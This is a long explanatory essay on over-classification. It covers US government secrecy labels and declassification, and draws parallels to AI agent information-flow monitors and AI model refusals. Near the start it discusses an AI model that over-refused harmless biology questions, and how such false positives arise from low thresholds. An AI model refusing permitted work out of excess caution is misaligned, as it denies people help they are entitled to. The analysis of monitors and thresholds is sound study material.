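# Over-classification and the authority to declassify, from government secrets to AI safeguards

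## Why cautious labels accumulate, and what it takes to remove one

Over-classification means restricting information that needs no restriction, or restricting it more tightly or for longer than necessary. The term is used mainly in the study of government secrecy. Goitein (2023), in testimony to the US Senate for the Brennan Center for Justice, a law and policy institute, traced official complaints about the problem back to 1956, when a Defense Department committee warned that it had "reached serious proportions". A similar problem occurs in computer systems that track confidential data and in AI models that refuse harmless questions. All three settings use sensitivity labels, which are marks on a document, a piece of data, a request or a whole AI model that limit who may see or use it. Declassification means deliberately lowering or removing such a label. The person, body or program that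 may order this holds the release authority.

Goitein's examples include a US Navy report from the Second World War era, "Shark Attacks on Human Beings", which stayed secret until a House subcommittee asked about it in 1958. Of the 69 attacks it described, 55 dated from 1907 to 1940, and newspapers had already covered at least five of the other 14. The file also held a 1916 article from a museum quarterly about sharks near New York.

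A label on data can block an action in much the same way. *APPA* (Kravchenko, Liventsev and colleagues, 2026) describes a security monitor for AI agents, which are language models that carry out tasks with software tools. One tool in the paper's tests reads a confidential ledger and emails a packet of documents outside the company in a single step. If the ledger's label does not cover the recipient, the monitor stops the call before the tool reads or sends anything.

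The refused request comes from June 2026. A day after Anthropic released its AI model Claude Fable 5, The News International published *Why Anthropic's Mythos-class Claude Fable 5 refuses to answer basic biology questions* (2026). Anthropic loosened the safeguards that August, and its *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) gave examples of everyday questions that should now get through more often, such as how to interpret a lab result. Until then, the system had often passed such questions to a less capable model, which is called a fallback.

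### Two errors and a threshold

Each of these labels depends on a guess about whether the report could help an enemy, whether the outsider could misuse the ledger, or whether the person asking about biology wanted to make a weapon. (In the ledger case, the guess was made by whoever labelled the ledger and wrote the rule, not by the monitor.) A wrong guess can be a false positive, which restricts a harmless item, or a false negative, which lets a harmful one through. Any method short of perfect knowledge will produce some of each, so people have to decide how many of one to accept in order to avoid the other.

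A short calculation gives the answer. Let p be the probability that releasing an item does harm, C the cost of a needless restriction and L the loss from a harmful release, and suppose that correct decisions cost nothing. Restricting the item then costs (1 − p)C on average, since the restriction is needless with probability 1 − p. Releasing it costs pL on average. Restriction is the cheaper choice when pL is greater than (1 − p)C, which rearranges to

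p > C / (C + L)

This is a standard result in the branch of machine learning that deals with unequal penalties for different errors. The usual reference is Elkan's *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning* (2001).

With C = 1 and L = 999, the threshold is 0.1%. If a thousand documents each have exactly that probability of being harmful, on average one of them is. Restricting them all would do an expected 999 units of harm, and so would releasing them all. With these values, it can be reasonable to keep a set of labels even if 99.9% of them are unnecessary. A count of false positives therefore proves little until someone has estimated both the harm of restricting a harmless document and the harm of releasing a harmful one.

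Some institutions openly choose a very low threshold for withholding information. Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models directs them to withhold content that would give real help to someone trying to make a biological weapon, even when the person asking is probably doing vaccine research. A biological attack would do so much harm that even a small chance of enabling one outweighs the likely harm to an honest researcher.

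The rule is easy to abuse because L is usually imagined. An official who puts the loss at ten million instead of 999 gets a threshold of one in ten million, which almost anything meets. The rule also assumes that the label works. If restriction prevents only a fraction e of the expected harm, the threshold becomes C/(C + eL). For information that is already half public, e might be 1%, which raises the threshold in the example from 0.1% to about 9%. For a magazine article from 1916, e is close to zero, so no estimate of what an enemy could do with it would justify a secrecy stamp.

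A different problem arises when the person who sets a label bears little of the harm it does. Suppose an official faces the whole of L if something leaks but feels only a hundredth of C when a label is needless. The official's threshold is then 0.01/(0.01 + 999), or about 0.001%, which means one document in 100,000 is harmful. Restricting 100,000 such documents spares society a loss of 999 but imposes a loss of about 100,000, of which the official feels about 1,000. So 0.1% may well be the right threshold for society, while 0.001% is a result of bad incentives, even though the official weighs the losses sensibly in both cases. The distortion comes from the imbalance, since an official who felt a hundredth of both losses would return to 0.1%.

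The bodies that have looked at American secrecy agree on the direction of the imbalance but haven't measured it, so the hundredth is only an illustration. According to Goitein, the 1956 committee observed that superiors may severely criticize a subordinate who lets sensitive information out but rarely criticize one who over-protects it. The 9/11 Commission wrote that "no one has to pay the long-term costs of over-classifying information". Goitein adds that the harms of needless secrecy spread over many people, and that nobody is likely to trace them to one official.

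Lin (2015), in *A Proposal to Reduce Government Overclassification of Information Related to National Security*, made the same point in economic terms: classification is a free good to the people who classify, and people overuse free goods. He proposed charging for each classified word, at a price that rises with the level of secrecy. In his example, a document with 450 secret words at 5 points each and 200 top secret words at 50 points each scores 12,250, while its 4,000 unclassified words cost nothing. An office would pay from a fixed budget and could spend some or all of what it saved on other work. The charge falls on justified labels as well as needless ones, but this makes almost no difference when harm is improbable. If an official faces all of L and pays a flat fee of 1 for every label, restricting is worthwhile when p exceeds 1/999, practically the same 0.1% as before. The hard part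 is choosing the fee, and Lin's figures are only illustrative.

Instructions to use better judgment don't change the consequences an official faces for classifying or releasing information. A 2009 presidential order told US officials not to classify information if they had significant doubts that it needed protection, which on its face is a much higher threshold than 0.1%. The Brennan Center called the order an important first step but expected it to fail, because it did not change the skewed incentives and nobody ordinarily reviews a classifier's judgment. In 2017 the Office of the Director of National Intelligence went further and rejected eliminating all risk, which would mean a threshold of zero, as a basis for agencies' classification guides. The Federation of American Scientists agreed with the principle but objected that its proponents typically give no concrete example of information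 that a risk avoider would classify and a risk manager would release. Without such examples, each official keeps using their own estimate of L.

### How labels accumulate

So far this section has treated each item separately. But most documents and data sets draw on earlier ones, which creates a second way for cautious labels to accumulate, even without bad incentives.

Cautious labels accumulate under a rule called the join, which gives a result a label at least as strict as that of each input. Kravchenko and colleagues apply it to lists of permitted readers. When an agent combines two files, only people on both lists may read the result, so adding a file can shorten the list but never lengthen it. A rougher form of the rule applies to paper documents. Lin notes that one classified fact gives its whole paragraph the same classification. Officials then carry the marking into later documents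 that use the information, which is called derivative classification.

The join is cautious for a good reason. A summary may reveal what was in its sources, and checking whether it does takes time and skill. But the arithmetic is severe. Suppose each source is sensitive with probability q, independently of the others. A product of n sources escapes a label only if none of them is sensitive, which has probability (1 − q)^n. It therefore carries a label with probability

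1 − (1 − q)^n

If 5% of sources are sensitive and a report draws on 20 of them, the probability is 64%.

| Sources combined | 1% of sources sensitive | 5% of sources sensitive |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 5% |
| 5 | 5% | 23% |
| 20 | 18% | 64% |
| 100 | 63% | 99.4% |

The last row also shows what happens when products are used as sources. A briefing that draws on five reports, each with 20 sources the others don't use, rests on 100 sources. It will almost certainly carry a label, even though 95% of the underlying material is harmless.

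The formula assumes that one sensitive source is enough to get a product labelled, however little of that source reaches it. It also assumes that there are only two levels, labelled and unlabelled, and that nobody lowers a label along the way. Finally, it assumes that the labels on the sources are correct. If people over-label at the start, q is the share of labelled sources and the result is worse.

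The share of reports that carry a label depends most on whether sensitive sources are spread independently, and in practice they tend to cluster. A report on submarines draws on many secret files, while a report on catering draws on none. In the extreme case, where the 20 sources of any given report are either all sensitive or all harmless, only 5% of reports carry a label. Gregory, Domico and colleagues (2026), in *The Limits of Information-Flow Control Enforcement for Agentic Systems*, found an effect of this kind in simulated teams of AI agents. Each task had 20 tool calls, ten of which brought in sensitive data. When the sensitive calls were assigned to particular agents instead of scattered at random, a smaller share of all calls received a high-sensitivity label. Better design slowed this spread, which they call label creep, but could not stop it, because the agents keep a memory, take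 on the strictest label they encounter and have no way to lower one.

The formula counts labels, so a figure of 64% includes some reports that really do reveal a secret. The share that is over-classified is therefore lower, and it depends on what each report reveals about its sensitive sources, which the join does not take into account.

### Caution, error and growth

People tend to put all excessive labelling down to one cause, usually timidity. There are at least three, and they call for different remedies.

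Being cautious means choosing a low threshold. An AI developer does this when it sets a safety margin, a band of probably harmless requests that it blocks on purpose. The margin produces false positives even when every estimate of p is accurate. To reduce these false positives, somebody has to argue about C and L, or change who bears them.

Error is a wrong estimate of p. A secrecy stamp on a published museum article is an error at any sensible threshold, and better information would have prevented it. In machine systems, training for caution can itself cause error. Engineers often weight the two kinds of error by their unequal costs during training, so that the model learns to be careful. *Misaligned by Design* (2025) tested this practice on pneumonia detection in chest X-rays and on a standard set of images, and found that it made predictions worse, even when judged by the weighted costs.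 In both cases, training the model without the weights and adjusting its decisions afterwards worked better. The paper's proposed explanation is that the weights push the model towards the right choice but weaken the reward for learning to tell the cases apart. An institution that tries to be careful in this way can end up making more errors of both kinds than necessary.

Over-classification grows when labels can rise and nothing brings them down, even if the threshold for classifying is high and nobody makes a mistake. A document that draws on several sources takes the join of their labels, which is at least as restrictive as any one of them, so high labels spread from document to document. A single document can also become over-classified as it ages. A ship's position is worth hiding this week and worthless to an enemy a year later, but the document keeps its original stamp.

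More than one of these can apply to the same label. The shark report contained an error from the first day, and it also stayed secret for more than a decade after the war. The cause is hard to identify from totals alone. Anthropic measured about an 85% drop in biology fallbacks after its August update, and either a higher threshold or a more accurate filter could produce a drop of that size.

### Four questions for every case

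A label may come from a fresh decision, from copying, from an automatic join or from a blanket rule over a whole subject. Raising a label is generally easy, for a defensible reason. Under Anthropic's constitution, for example, models should be warier of instructions that unlock behavior than of instructions to be more restrained. If the user's turn contains a request not to curse, supposedly from the business running the service, the model can simply comply, because a forged request of that sort does no damage. A request to relax the rules needs some proof of its origin. Each such asymmetry is sensible, but together they push labels upwards.

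Cautious labels lead to lost work and withheld knowledge, and sometimes they weaken security. Goitein argues that over-classification makes officials lose respect for the system and cut corners in protecting secrets, and that it increases the number of people who need access. If she is right, false positives cause some false negatives, and a very low threshold for labeling gives less protection than the simple rule suggests.

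Kravchenko and colleagues prove that, within their system, an agent cannot clear a block on a recipient by taking in more data. Clearing it requires a step somebody has authorized in advance, such as a ruling on a single email or a program that strips the secrets out of the text. Release authority can therefore be very narrow. *Agent libOS* (2026), a design for software that runs AI agents, cites earlier research that sorts release rules by what they release, who may release it, where and when. Each release in its own design works only once, for one sender, one destination and one exact piece of content.

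An official deciding whether to declassify a document faces the same lopsided risks as the one who classified it, and refusing is the safe choice for both. Lin reports the view of Steven Aftergood, a specialist on government secrecy, that the successful American mechanisms all let somebody reconsider the decision from "perspectives other than that of the original classifier". Decisions to release need a check too, because an official under pressure to be helpful can release something harmful, and the person who requested it has little reason to report the mistake.

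## Secrecy labels in the United States government: how they spread and what they cost

Presidents, not Congress, have written most of the rules for American government secrecy. The current rules are in President Obama's *Executive Order 13526* (2009). The Information Security Oversight Office, part of the National Archives, supervises the classification system for the president. The order still applied in August 2026, according to the office's *Reforming the “Court of Last Resort” for Declassification Decisions* (2026), and no replacement had appeared by early December.

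An official may classify information only on a reasonable expectation that its unauthorized disclosure would damage national security. The expected damage sets the level.

| Level | Expected result of disclosure |
|---|---|
| Confidential | Damage to national security |
| Secret | Serious damage |
| Top Secret | Exceptionally grave damage |

The information must also fall into one of eight categories, such as military plans, intelligence sources or foreign relations. Officials may not use a label to hide lawbreaking or inefficiency, or to prevent embarrassment. If they have significant doubt about the right level, they must choose the lower one.

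The order doesn't define "serious" or "exceptionally grave", and agencies can read the same words differently. In *It's Past Time to Fix Overclassification. Here's Where to Start* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2026), Lauren Harper describes the State Department approving documents for release and the CIA insisting that they stay secret. The classifying official must be able to identify or describe the damage, but the document needs only a short reason. Classifiers usually write a reference such as "1.4(a)", the order's paragraph on military plans (Goitein and Shapiro, *Reducing Overclassification Through Accountability*, 2011), so a later reader learns the type of information but not the expected damage.

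The test also leaves out one side of the threshold rule. Officials have to consider the harm from a disclosure, but not what colleagues, other agencies or the public lose if the information stays secret.

### Few deciders, many copiers

Original classification is the first decision that a piece of information is secret. Only the president, the vice president, agency heads and other officials with written authority may make it. The Information Security Oversight Office's *Fiscal Year 2024 Annual Report to the President of the United States* (2025) lists 1,661 officials with delegated authority in 19 agencies: 694 for Top Secret, 963 for Secret and 4 for Confidential. The government once had more than 13,000 original classifiers, and the number had fallen to 2,378 by fiscal 2010. Even 1,661 may be more than the government needs. At one agency the office inspected, four people held the authority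 and none had used it in nearly 15 years.

Reducing this number has little effect on how many labels there are, because nearly all of them come from derivative classification, in which someone copies an existing marking into a new document. That person needs access to the information, but not the authority to judge whether its release would cause damage. More than 2.4 million people had such access in 2009.

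A derivative classifier either copies the marking from a source document or looks it up in a classification guide. A guide lists the facts about a subject that need protection and gives the classification level and duration for each. The Federation of American Scientists has called the guides the "detailed operating instructions" of the system. Goitein told the Senate that many guides run to hundreds of pages. A review that the oversight office reported in 2018 covered 2,865 guides and led agencies to cancel 221.

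A precise classification guide leaves little for the employee applying it to decide, but some guides are vague. Goitein and Shapiro quote State Department criteria that call for classifying information about certain international disputes if its release might "inflame emotions, or otherwise prejudice U.S. interests". Almost any frank remark about a border conflict could do that, so the employee has to make the judgment that the system reserves for original classifiers.

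### From a decision to an email thread

Suppose the Navy has a new sonar that can detect a certain type of submarine 40 kilometers away. In 2026 an official with the authority to classify information decides that an enemy who knew the range could stay just outside it, and that this would seriously damage national security. The official classifies the range as Secret for ten years and records the decision in the sonar's classification guide. Nobody has to weigh the harm again until the label comes up for review.

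An analyst then writes a 30-page budget briefing. One paragraph mentions the range, so the analyst checks the guide and marks that paragraph "S" for Secret. Most of the others get a "U" for Unclassified. The whole briefing takes the highest level of anything in it, so it is Secret. It also cites an intelligence report that stays secret until 2051. Obama's order keeps a document with several sources secret for as long as any of those sources, so the briefing stays secret until 2051 too.

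A colleague copies the range from the briefing into an email. The paragraph marks show its classification level but not when the classification ends. Unless the colleague checks the guide, the email will carry the briefing's end date, and the range will stay classified for 15 more years, though nobody decided that it should. Eleven people reply, some to discuss the sonar and others only to agree to a meeting, and every reply that includes the first message is also Secret. The join applies to dates as well as levels.

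Under the order, writers should limit the effect, where practicable, by moving a small amount of classified information into a separate addendum, but they don't always do so. The Moynihan Commission, a bipartisan body that reported to Congress in 1997, described a memo about an agency's "family day" for employees' relatives. The memo was classified Confidential because the person who signed it worked under cover. Without the name, it would have been unclassified.

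Copies can also stay secret after the government has released the same information elsewhere. In 2004 the Defense Intelligence Agency blacked out parts of a biographical sketch of Augusto Pinochet, the former Chilean dictator, including the fact that he drank scotch and pisco sours. The Clinton administration had already declassified the document, according to Goitein and Shapiro.

### Secret without a decision

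Congress wrote separate rules for nuclear information. In 1946 it created a category called Restricted Data, which it redefined in the Atomic Energy Act of 1954. The category covers all data on the design, manufacture or use of atomic weapons, on the production of special nuclear material such as plutonium and enriched uranium, and on the use of that material to produce energy. The only exception is data that the government has removed from the category. A new idea for an atomic bomb is therefore secret as soon as somebody has it, which is why people often call such information "born secret". Obama's order does not change these rules.

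The Act makes nuclear information secret by default, whereas the order requires an official to decide to classify information. No official has to make that decision for nuclear information or describe the damage its release would cause, so an auditor has no original decision to examine.

The Act can also apply to people who never worked for the government. In 1979 the Justice Department used it to obtain a court order blocking the magazine *The Progressive* from printing an article on how a hydrogen bomb works. The author had relied on unclassified sources. The government dropped the case after a newspaper published similar information.

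The best argument for the rule is the size of the possible loss. A physicist could publish a workable weapon design before any official had seen it, and classifying it afterward would not make it secret again. The argument is weaker for the part of the definition that covers energy, which includes a great deal of ordinary reactor engineering unless someone removes it.

### How many labels there are

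In fiscal 2010 agencies reported 224,734 original classification decisions and 76,571,211 derivative ones, or about 340 for each original. In fiscal 2017 they reported 58,501 original decisions and 49 million derivative ones, or about 840 for each original. These ratios don't show how often officials copied any particular decision, because a document written this year may draw on a decision from 20 years ago.

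These figures are not reliable evidence of a trend, because in 2010 some agencies were not yet counting all their electronic documents. It is also hard to decide what to count. Under the order, restating classified information in a new form is derivative classification, but reproducing it is not, and an email reply that includes the earlier thread does some of both. One agency told the Information Security Oversight Office that it had created hundreds of classified documents, but inspectors found mostly email replies and forwards.

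The office has published no government-wide count since the one for fiscal 2017, so at the end of 2026 the public can't tell from official totals whether the government is creating more secrets or fewer. Harper attributes the lack of newer counts to agency data so poor and inconsistent that the totals were effectively useless. Even with better data, the volume of classification would not measure its quality, as the Federation of American Scientists pointed out in 2018.

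### How many are needless

Officials have often estimated the share of secrets that need no protection. Some of these estimates are impressions. Others come from document reviews, but people chose those documents because they already doubted the secrecy label or wanted the contents.

| Figure | Who or what it comes from | Basis | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% needless | Rodney McDaniel, a National Security Council official under President Reagan | Personal estimate | Goitein |
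| 50% needless | Carol Haave, a senior Defense Department official, in 2004 | Personal estimate, given to a House subcommittee | Goitein |
| Perhaps as much as 90% of scientific and technical material | Defense Science Board task force, 1970 | Judgment of an expert panel | Goitein |
| 92% of pages released at least in part | Requests from the public, fiscal 1996 to 2010 | Agencies' reviews of documents that requesters picked | Goitein and Shapiro |
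| 16% of challenges successful at least in part | Cleared employees, fiscal 2010 | Reviews of 722 disputed labels | Goitein and Shapiro |
| 8% of challenges successful | Government employees, fiscal 2017 | Reviews of hundreds of disputed labels | Federation of American Scientists |

The reviews produce rates from 8% to 92% partly because they measure different things, so none of the rates represents the whole system. Members of the public often request old documents, and the agency decides whether the contents need protection now. A label that is needless today may have been right when an official applied it. A page can also count as partly released even if most of it stays blacked out. Employees are more likely to dispute current labels, and some of them argue that information needs more protection.

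A good estimate of over-classification would need a random sample and reviewers with no stake in the result. The oversight office's inspections come closest, though they are small. In fiscal 2024 its inspectors read 161 classified documents at five agencies and found errors or discrepancies in 34% of them. The most common fault was a missing list of sources, without which a reviewer can't trace a label back to the decision that is supposed to justify it. Others included wrong durations and wrong entries for who had classified the document. Inspectors also check whether the classification level is too high or too low, but the office published no figure for that, so the 34% is not a rate of over-classification.

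The office also reviewed nine classification guides that year, from the Commerce Department, the State Department and DARPA, the Pentagon's advanced research agency. Eight were deficient. Two lacked a signature or failed to name the proper original classifier, two did not give a level for every element, and one did not properly specify when secrecy should end. Three gave no specific reasons for classification or left too much of the decision to the user. Nine guides are too few to represent the total of more than 2,000. Inspectors also found that one agency had a guide that met the rules, but none of the employees they interviewed used it or knew it existed.

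### Why classifying is the safe choice

On paper, Obama's order provides the same sanctions, up to removal from the job, for negligently disclosing properly classified information and for negligently classifying information in violation of the rules. Supervisors must also take classification authority away from people who show a pattern of error.

The imbalance that a Defense Department committee described in 1956 persists. Goitein testified that nobody has ever faced serious consequences for classifying wrongly, and that agencies have no way to find the people who do it. Part of the reason is that a leak can make the news, while a needless "S" beside a paragraph looks the same as a necessary one.

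Goitein and Shapiro describe other pressures besides fear of punishment. Some agencies have a culture of secrecy. Busy officials save time by not thinking about each label. Secrecy also makes a policy easier to carry out, since fewer people can object to it, and it can hide misconduct. In 1947 an official of the Atomic Energy Commission ordered that documents about radiation experiments on humans be kept secret if they might harm public opinion or lead to lawsuits. Better training would not have changed that order, because the misuse of secrecy was deliberate.

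Goitein and Shapiro propose six changes:

- Officials would explain each classification decision on a short electronic form.
- Each agency's inspector general, an internal watchdog, would run spot audits to find people who seriously over-classify, and would audit them again later.
- Repeated bad results would bring escalating consequences for the official, the managers and the agency.
- Agencies would spend at least 8% of their classification budgets on training.
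- Derivative classifiers would face no penalty for leaving information unmarked when its status was ambiguous.
- Employees could challenge labels anonymously and would receive a small cash award if they won.

The audits would make officials bear more of the consequences of a needless label, and the protection for derivative classifiers would make them less afraid of releasing something by mistake. That protection looks like the cheapest of the six because it needs no new staff. It would apply only where guidance is unclear, which is often the case if the nine guides are even roughly typical.

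If each form took one minute, officials would spend about 800,000 hours a year on the 49 million derivative decisions, equal to some 400 full-time jobs, but less than 1,000 hours on the 58,501 original decisions. It would therefore make sense to start with original decisions, where one good explanation can guide hundreds of later documents. The National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, which analyzes maps and satellite images, already requires for each original decision a written justification, a description of the damage and an unclassified paraphrase of the secret. The oversight office called this a best practice, according to the Federation of American Scientists.

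An audit could punish a reasonable decision, because the auditor has to decide whether a disclosure would cause "serious" damage, and the State Department and the CIA can disagree about that. Goitein and Shapiro recommended a pilot project in one or more agencies that would closely track the costs and benefits. Fifteen years later, Harper was still asking Congress for financial penalties for the leaders of agencies that habitually over-classify, and for awards to employees who successfully challenge labels.

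### The case for caution

Officials who lean towards secrecy have reasons beyond protecting themselves. An agency can remove a needless label later, but it can't take back a secret that a foreign intelligence service has learned. Goitein and Shapiro accept that releasing the wrong information can endanger lives. Other governments also share intelligence on the understanding that it will stay secret, and under Obama's order any unauthorized disclosure of such material is presumed to do damage.

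Harmless facts can also reveal a secret when somebody puts them together. Someone with a record of a port's fuel deliveries, a crew's leave calendar and an invoice for cold-weather clothing could work out when a submarine will sail and roughly where it is going. Lawyers call this the mosaic theory, and the Supreme Court accepted a version of it in *CIA v. Sims* (1985).

The order partly addresses this problem by letting officials classify a compilation of unclassified items if it reveals a connection that the separate items don't and that meets the usual damage test. The label applies only to the compilation, so the invoice stays unclassified. A system that only copied the strictest label among the sources would leave the compilation unlabeled, because none of the three sources has a label.

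But the rule gives no protection if the three items are released separately and an enemy combines them, so a careful official may want to withhold the invoice too. The official cannot realistically check every combination, because 1,000 documents contain 499,500 pairs and an enemy may hold other pieces that the official has never seen.

This reasoning makes almost any document look slightly more dangerous, so it doesn't help officials tell the invoice that matters from the thousands that don't. An official who relies on it should be able to name the other pieces, at least roughly, and explain what they would reveal together. Government analysts also work by combining fragments, so a label that keeps a fragment from an enemy may also keep it from a colleague who would have understood it.

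### What secrecy costs

The 9/11 Commission found failures of this kind. The CIA did not tell the FBI that one future hijacker had entered the United States or that another had obtained a US visa. The commission criticized a system in which people must show a "need to know" before receiving information. In a passage that Goitein and Shapiro quote, it wrote that such a system assumes "the risk of inadvertent disclosure outweighs the benefits of wider sharing".

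The failures to share information are well documented, but it is much less certain how much over-classification contributed to them. Need-to-know rules also restrict correctly classified information, and nobody can establish that the FBI would have stopped the attacks. Later complaints are mostly assertions. A Washington police chief told Congress that federal agencies over-classified information her officers needed. In August 2026 the US Air Force asked companies for AI tools to help with classification, saying that the manual system slows data sharing, according to Intelligence Community News' *Air Force posts ACME RFI*. They may both be right, but each was asking for something, and neither gave a measurement.

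The government has tried to measure only the financial cost of secrecy. It reported spending $10.17 billion on security classification in fiscal 2010, including on clearances and secure buildings. That total left out the CIA, the National Security Agency and other large intelligence agencies, whose spending on secrecy is secret. Costs reached a new high in 2017. For fiscal 2024, the Information Security Oversight Office reported only the cost of security clearance investigations, just over $983 million, which can't be compared with the $10.17 billion. Even this narrower figure is unreliable. Agencies reported $1.5 billion for the same item in fiscal 2021, about $714 million in 2022 and about $300 million in 2023, and the office doesn't know whether their spending changed that much or only their accounting changed.

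All these sums cover necessary secrets as well as needless ones. Goitein and Shapiro knew of no study of what the government would save by over-classifying less. It would save some money, since in 1993 a locked cabinet for classified papers cost $2,160 and an ordinary one cost $174. But halving the number of secrets would cut costs by less than half, because a classified computer network costs about the same to run with half as many documents.

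Less evidence supports the claim that needless labels weaken respect for real secrets. The Defense Department committee of 1956 found a "casual attitude toward classified information" and compared the problem to Prohibition, the American ban on alcohol in the 1920s, which failed because many people saw no good reason to obey it. This explanation is plausible, and a former head of the oversight office has said much the same, but both are observations by insiders. Nobody has compared leaks from offices that over-classify a lot with those from offices that don't.

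Over-classification could also cause leaks by increasing the number of people who need clearances. In 2009, 2.4 million people had access to classified information, but it is unknown how many needed it only because of needless labels. Goitein and Shapiro cite WikiLeaks, which obtained nearly 400,000 Army field reports from Iraq and more than 250,000 diplomatic cables. That leak shows how much harm broad access can do. It is weaker evidence that over-classification erodes respect for labels, since someone set on leaking might have done so under a stricter system too.

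Secrecy can also keep people from correcting mistakes. After 2001, Justice Department lawyers wrote classified memos arguing that the laws against torture did not bind the president as commander in chief. Very few people could read the memos, so other government lawyers, including some in the same department, could not check the reasoning. The memos stayed in force until the office that had issued them got a new head, who found the reasoning flawed and withdrew them.

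## Who declassifies United States government records

The budget briefing that mentions the Navy's sonar will stay Secret until 2051 unless someone declassifies it sooner. There are six ways to do that, and in nearly all of them the briefing stays classified while people dispute whether to release it, so a delay has the same effect as a refusal.

| Route | What starts it | Who decides | Who can stop it | How long it takes |
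|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agency's own decision | An official notices that the secret no longer needs protection | The classifier, a successor, a supervisor or a delegate | The same people, by doing nothing | No deadline |
| Automatic declassification | A historically valuable record turns 25 | Nobody; the label lapses | An agency head with an approved exemption | 25, 50 or 75 years, sometimes longer |
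| Mandatory review | A request from the public | The agency | Any agency with information in the record | One year on paper, usually more |
| Staff challenge | An objection from someone with access | The agency | The agency | 120 days before the challenger can go to the appeals panel |
| Appeals panel | An appeal from a requester or challenger | Officials from six parts of the government | The president | Often more than ten years |
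| President | The president's own wish | The president | Nobody else in the executive branch | As little as a day |

### The agency that owns the secret

Under Obama's order, agencies must declassify information as soon as it no longer meets the test for classification. The authority to declassify belongs to the official who first classified the information, if that person still holds the same post, or to a successor or supervisor who also has classification authority. An agency head can also give this authority to other people in writing. The analyst who wrote the sonar briefing can't remove its classification label, despite having been allowed to apply it.

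No particular event starts this process. If a rival navy publishes the sonar's range in 2029, the official in charge should declassify it, but first has to notice the publication and then sign a release that brings no personal benefit and some risk of blame.

Officials may weigh the value of openness at this stage, which the original test leaves out. An agency head can release information that still meets the test if the public interest outweighs the expected damage. The order reserves this for "exceptional cases" and gives nobody a right to enforce it in court. The director of the Information Security Oversight Office can also require an agency to declassify information it classified in violation of the order. The agency may appeal to the president, and the information stays secret while the appeal is pending.

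For fiscal 2024, the Information Security Oversight Office counted the equivalent of only 1,384 full-time employees whose main duty was declassification. The largest group, 539, handled requests under the Freedom of Information Act, the general law on public access to federal records. Another 390 worked on automatic declassification, 97 on mandatory review and 23 on cases before the appeals panel.

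### Release by the calendar

Classified records are automatically declassified on December 31 of the year in which they turn 25, whether or not anybody has read them. An agency therefore has to act to keep a record secret, rather than to release it. The rule covers only records of permanent historical value.

An agency head may exempt specific information if its release would "clearly and demonstrably" have one of nine effects. These include exposing a human source, helping someone build weapons of mass destruction, weakening American codes and revealing war plans still in force. The agency must normally tell the appeals panel at least a year ahead what it wants to keep classified, why, and until when, and the panel can refuse. At 50 years, all exemptions end except those for human sources and key weapon designs, though agencies can ask for further exemptions in extraordinary cases. They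 need the panel's approval again to keep anything classified past 75 years.

The sonar's range might qualify under the exemption for advanced technology in weapon systems. The briefing's date could then move from 2051 to 2076.

In August 2026 the Information Security Oversight Office (2026) published a list of approved exemptions, *Agencies Eligible to Receive Referrals from Automatic Declassification at 25, 50, and 75 Years*. It names 32 agencies and parts of agencies. Seven of them, including the CIA, the National Security Agency and the US Mint, may keep some information secret beyond 75 years. The Mint's exemption covers emergency plans and the vulnerabilities of installations, and a weakness in a vault could well last for decades.

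Automatic declassification takes a lot of reading, because agencies look for exempt information before the deadline. In fiscal 2015 they reviewed 87.2 million pages under this and similar programs and declassified 36.8 million, or 42%, according to the National Coalition for History, an association of historical groups. Federal News Network's *Agencies with classified data seek automation* reported that agencies reviewed more than 83 million pages in fiscal 2017 and declassified 46 million. Not all the remaining pages were dangerous, since a reviewer may hold a page back only because it contains another agency's information.

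### Why several agencies review one record

An agency must ask a second agency to review any part of a record that contains the second agency's information or whose disclosure would affect its interests. This request is called a referral. It is needed because the first agency may not recognize what is sensitive. For example, a State Department reviewer may see an ordinary remark by a foreign minister where an intelligence officer would recognize that it came from a tapped telephone.

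A page is less likely to be released in full when more agencies have information in it. If each of k agencies would release its part in full with probability r, and they decide independently, the whole page is released with probability r^k. If r is 90%, five agencies would release only 59% of pages in full. An agency usually blacks out only its own information, so the public gets a page with every agency's redactions.

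Each additional agency that must review a record also makes delay more likely, because the decision has to wait for the slowest one. If each of five agencies independently has an 80% chance of answering within a year, all five will do so only 33% of the time. The true figures may be less extreme, because real agencies are not independent and a page that worries one may worry them all.

Obama's order created the National Declassification Center, part of the National Archives, to coordinate these reviews. The center began with a backlog of more than 400 million pages, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Classified Information Policy and Executive Order 13526*. If an agency does not answer one of the center's referrals within a year, that agency's information in the record is declassified. But if an agency does not answer a request from a member of the public, the requester gains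 only a right to appeal.

Agencies can also waive their right to review their information before another agency releases it. In June 2026 the State Department let other agencies release most of its Confidential information dated 2006 or earlier without a referral. It still asks to review anything about its confidential sources, members of royal families and certain nuclear negotiations. The Information Security Oversight Office (2026), in *Department of State Declassification Referral Waiver*, called this a best practice, partly because reviewers rely less on personal judgment about what to refer. An unsure reviewer can otherwise refer a page without bearing the resulting delay.

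### Asking for a particular record

Anyone who can describe a classified document well enough for an agency to find it can ask for a mandatory declassification review. The agency must review the document but does not have to release it. But agencies may turn down requests for records in certain intelligence files, for information involved in a lawsuit and for anything they have reviewed in the past two years. Information from the sitting president and his staff is also exempt.

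Agencies often declassify at least part of what people request. In fiscal 2015, according to the National Coalition for History, agencies reviewed 391,103 pages in response to requests. They declassified 62% in full and 28% in part, and kept 10% entirely secret.

If an agency refuses a request, the requester can appeal within the agency and then to the Interagency Security Classification Appeals Panel, or ISCAP. The National Security Archive, a private research group that collects declassified documents, reported in *ISCAP Directed to Help with FRUS Volume* that repeat reviews by agencies with an interest in a record were still the main cause of slow replies. Under rules reproduced by FindLaw, an appeal of a refusal by the National Archives goes back to every agency with an interest in the withheld material, so an appeal can repeat the whole round of reviews.

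Requesters can also appeal directly to the panel if an agency has not made an initial decision within a year or answered an internal appeal within 180 days. LLRX, an online journal on legal research, reported in 2024 that agencies rarely meet the one-year limit.

The deadlines are stricter for the public than for agencies. One person appealed to the FBI on August 24, 2021 and got no decision. The person then appealed to ISCAP, which refused the case and explained in a letter that the appeal had to arrive between February 20 and April 21, 2022. The FBI had also missed its 180-day deadline, but it only had to keep processing the original appeal.

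### The appeals panel

The Interagency Security Classification Appeals Panel dates from 1995. Its six members represent the State, Defense and Justice Departments, the National Archives, the National Security Advisor and the Director of National Intelligence. The CIA may add a voting member when the panel discusses CIA information. Intelligence officials could once veto the panel's decisions, but the Federation of American Scientists noted that Obama's order removed that power. An agency head who loses can now appeal only to the president.

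The panel has disagreed with agencies, at least in part, about four times out of five.

| Period | Documents decided | Released in full | Released in part | Kept secret | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
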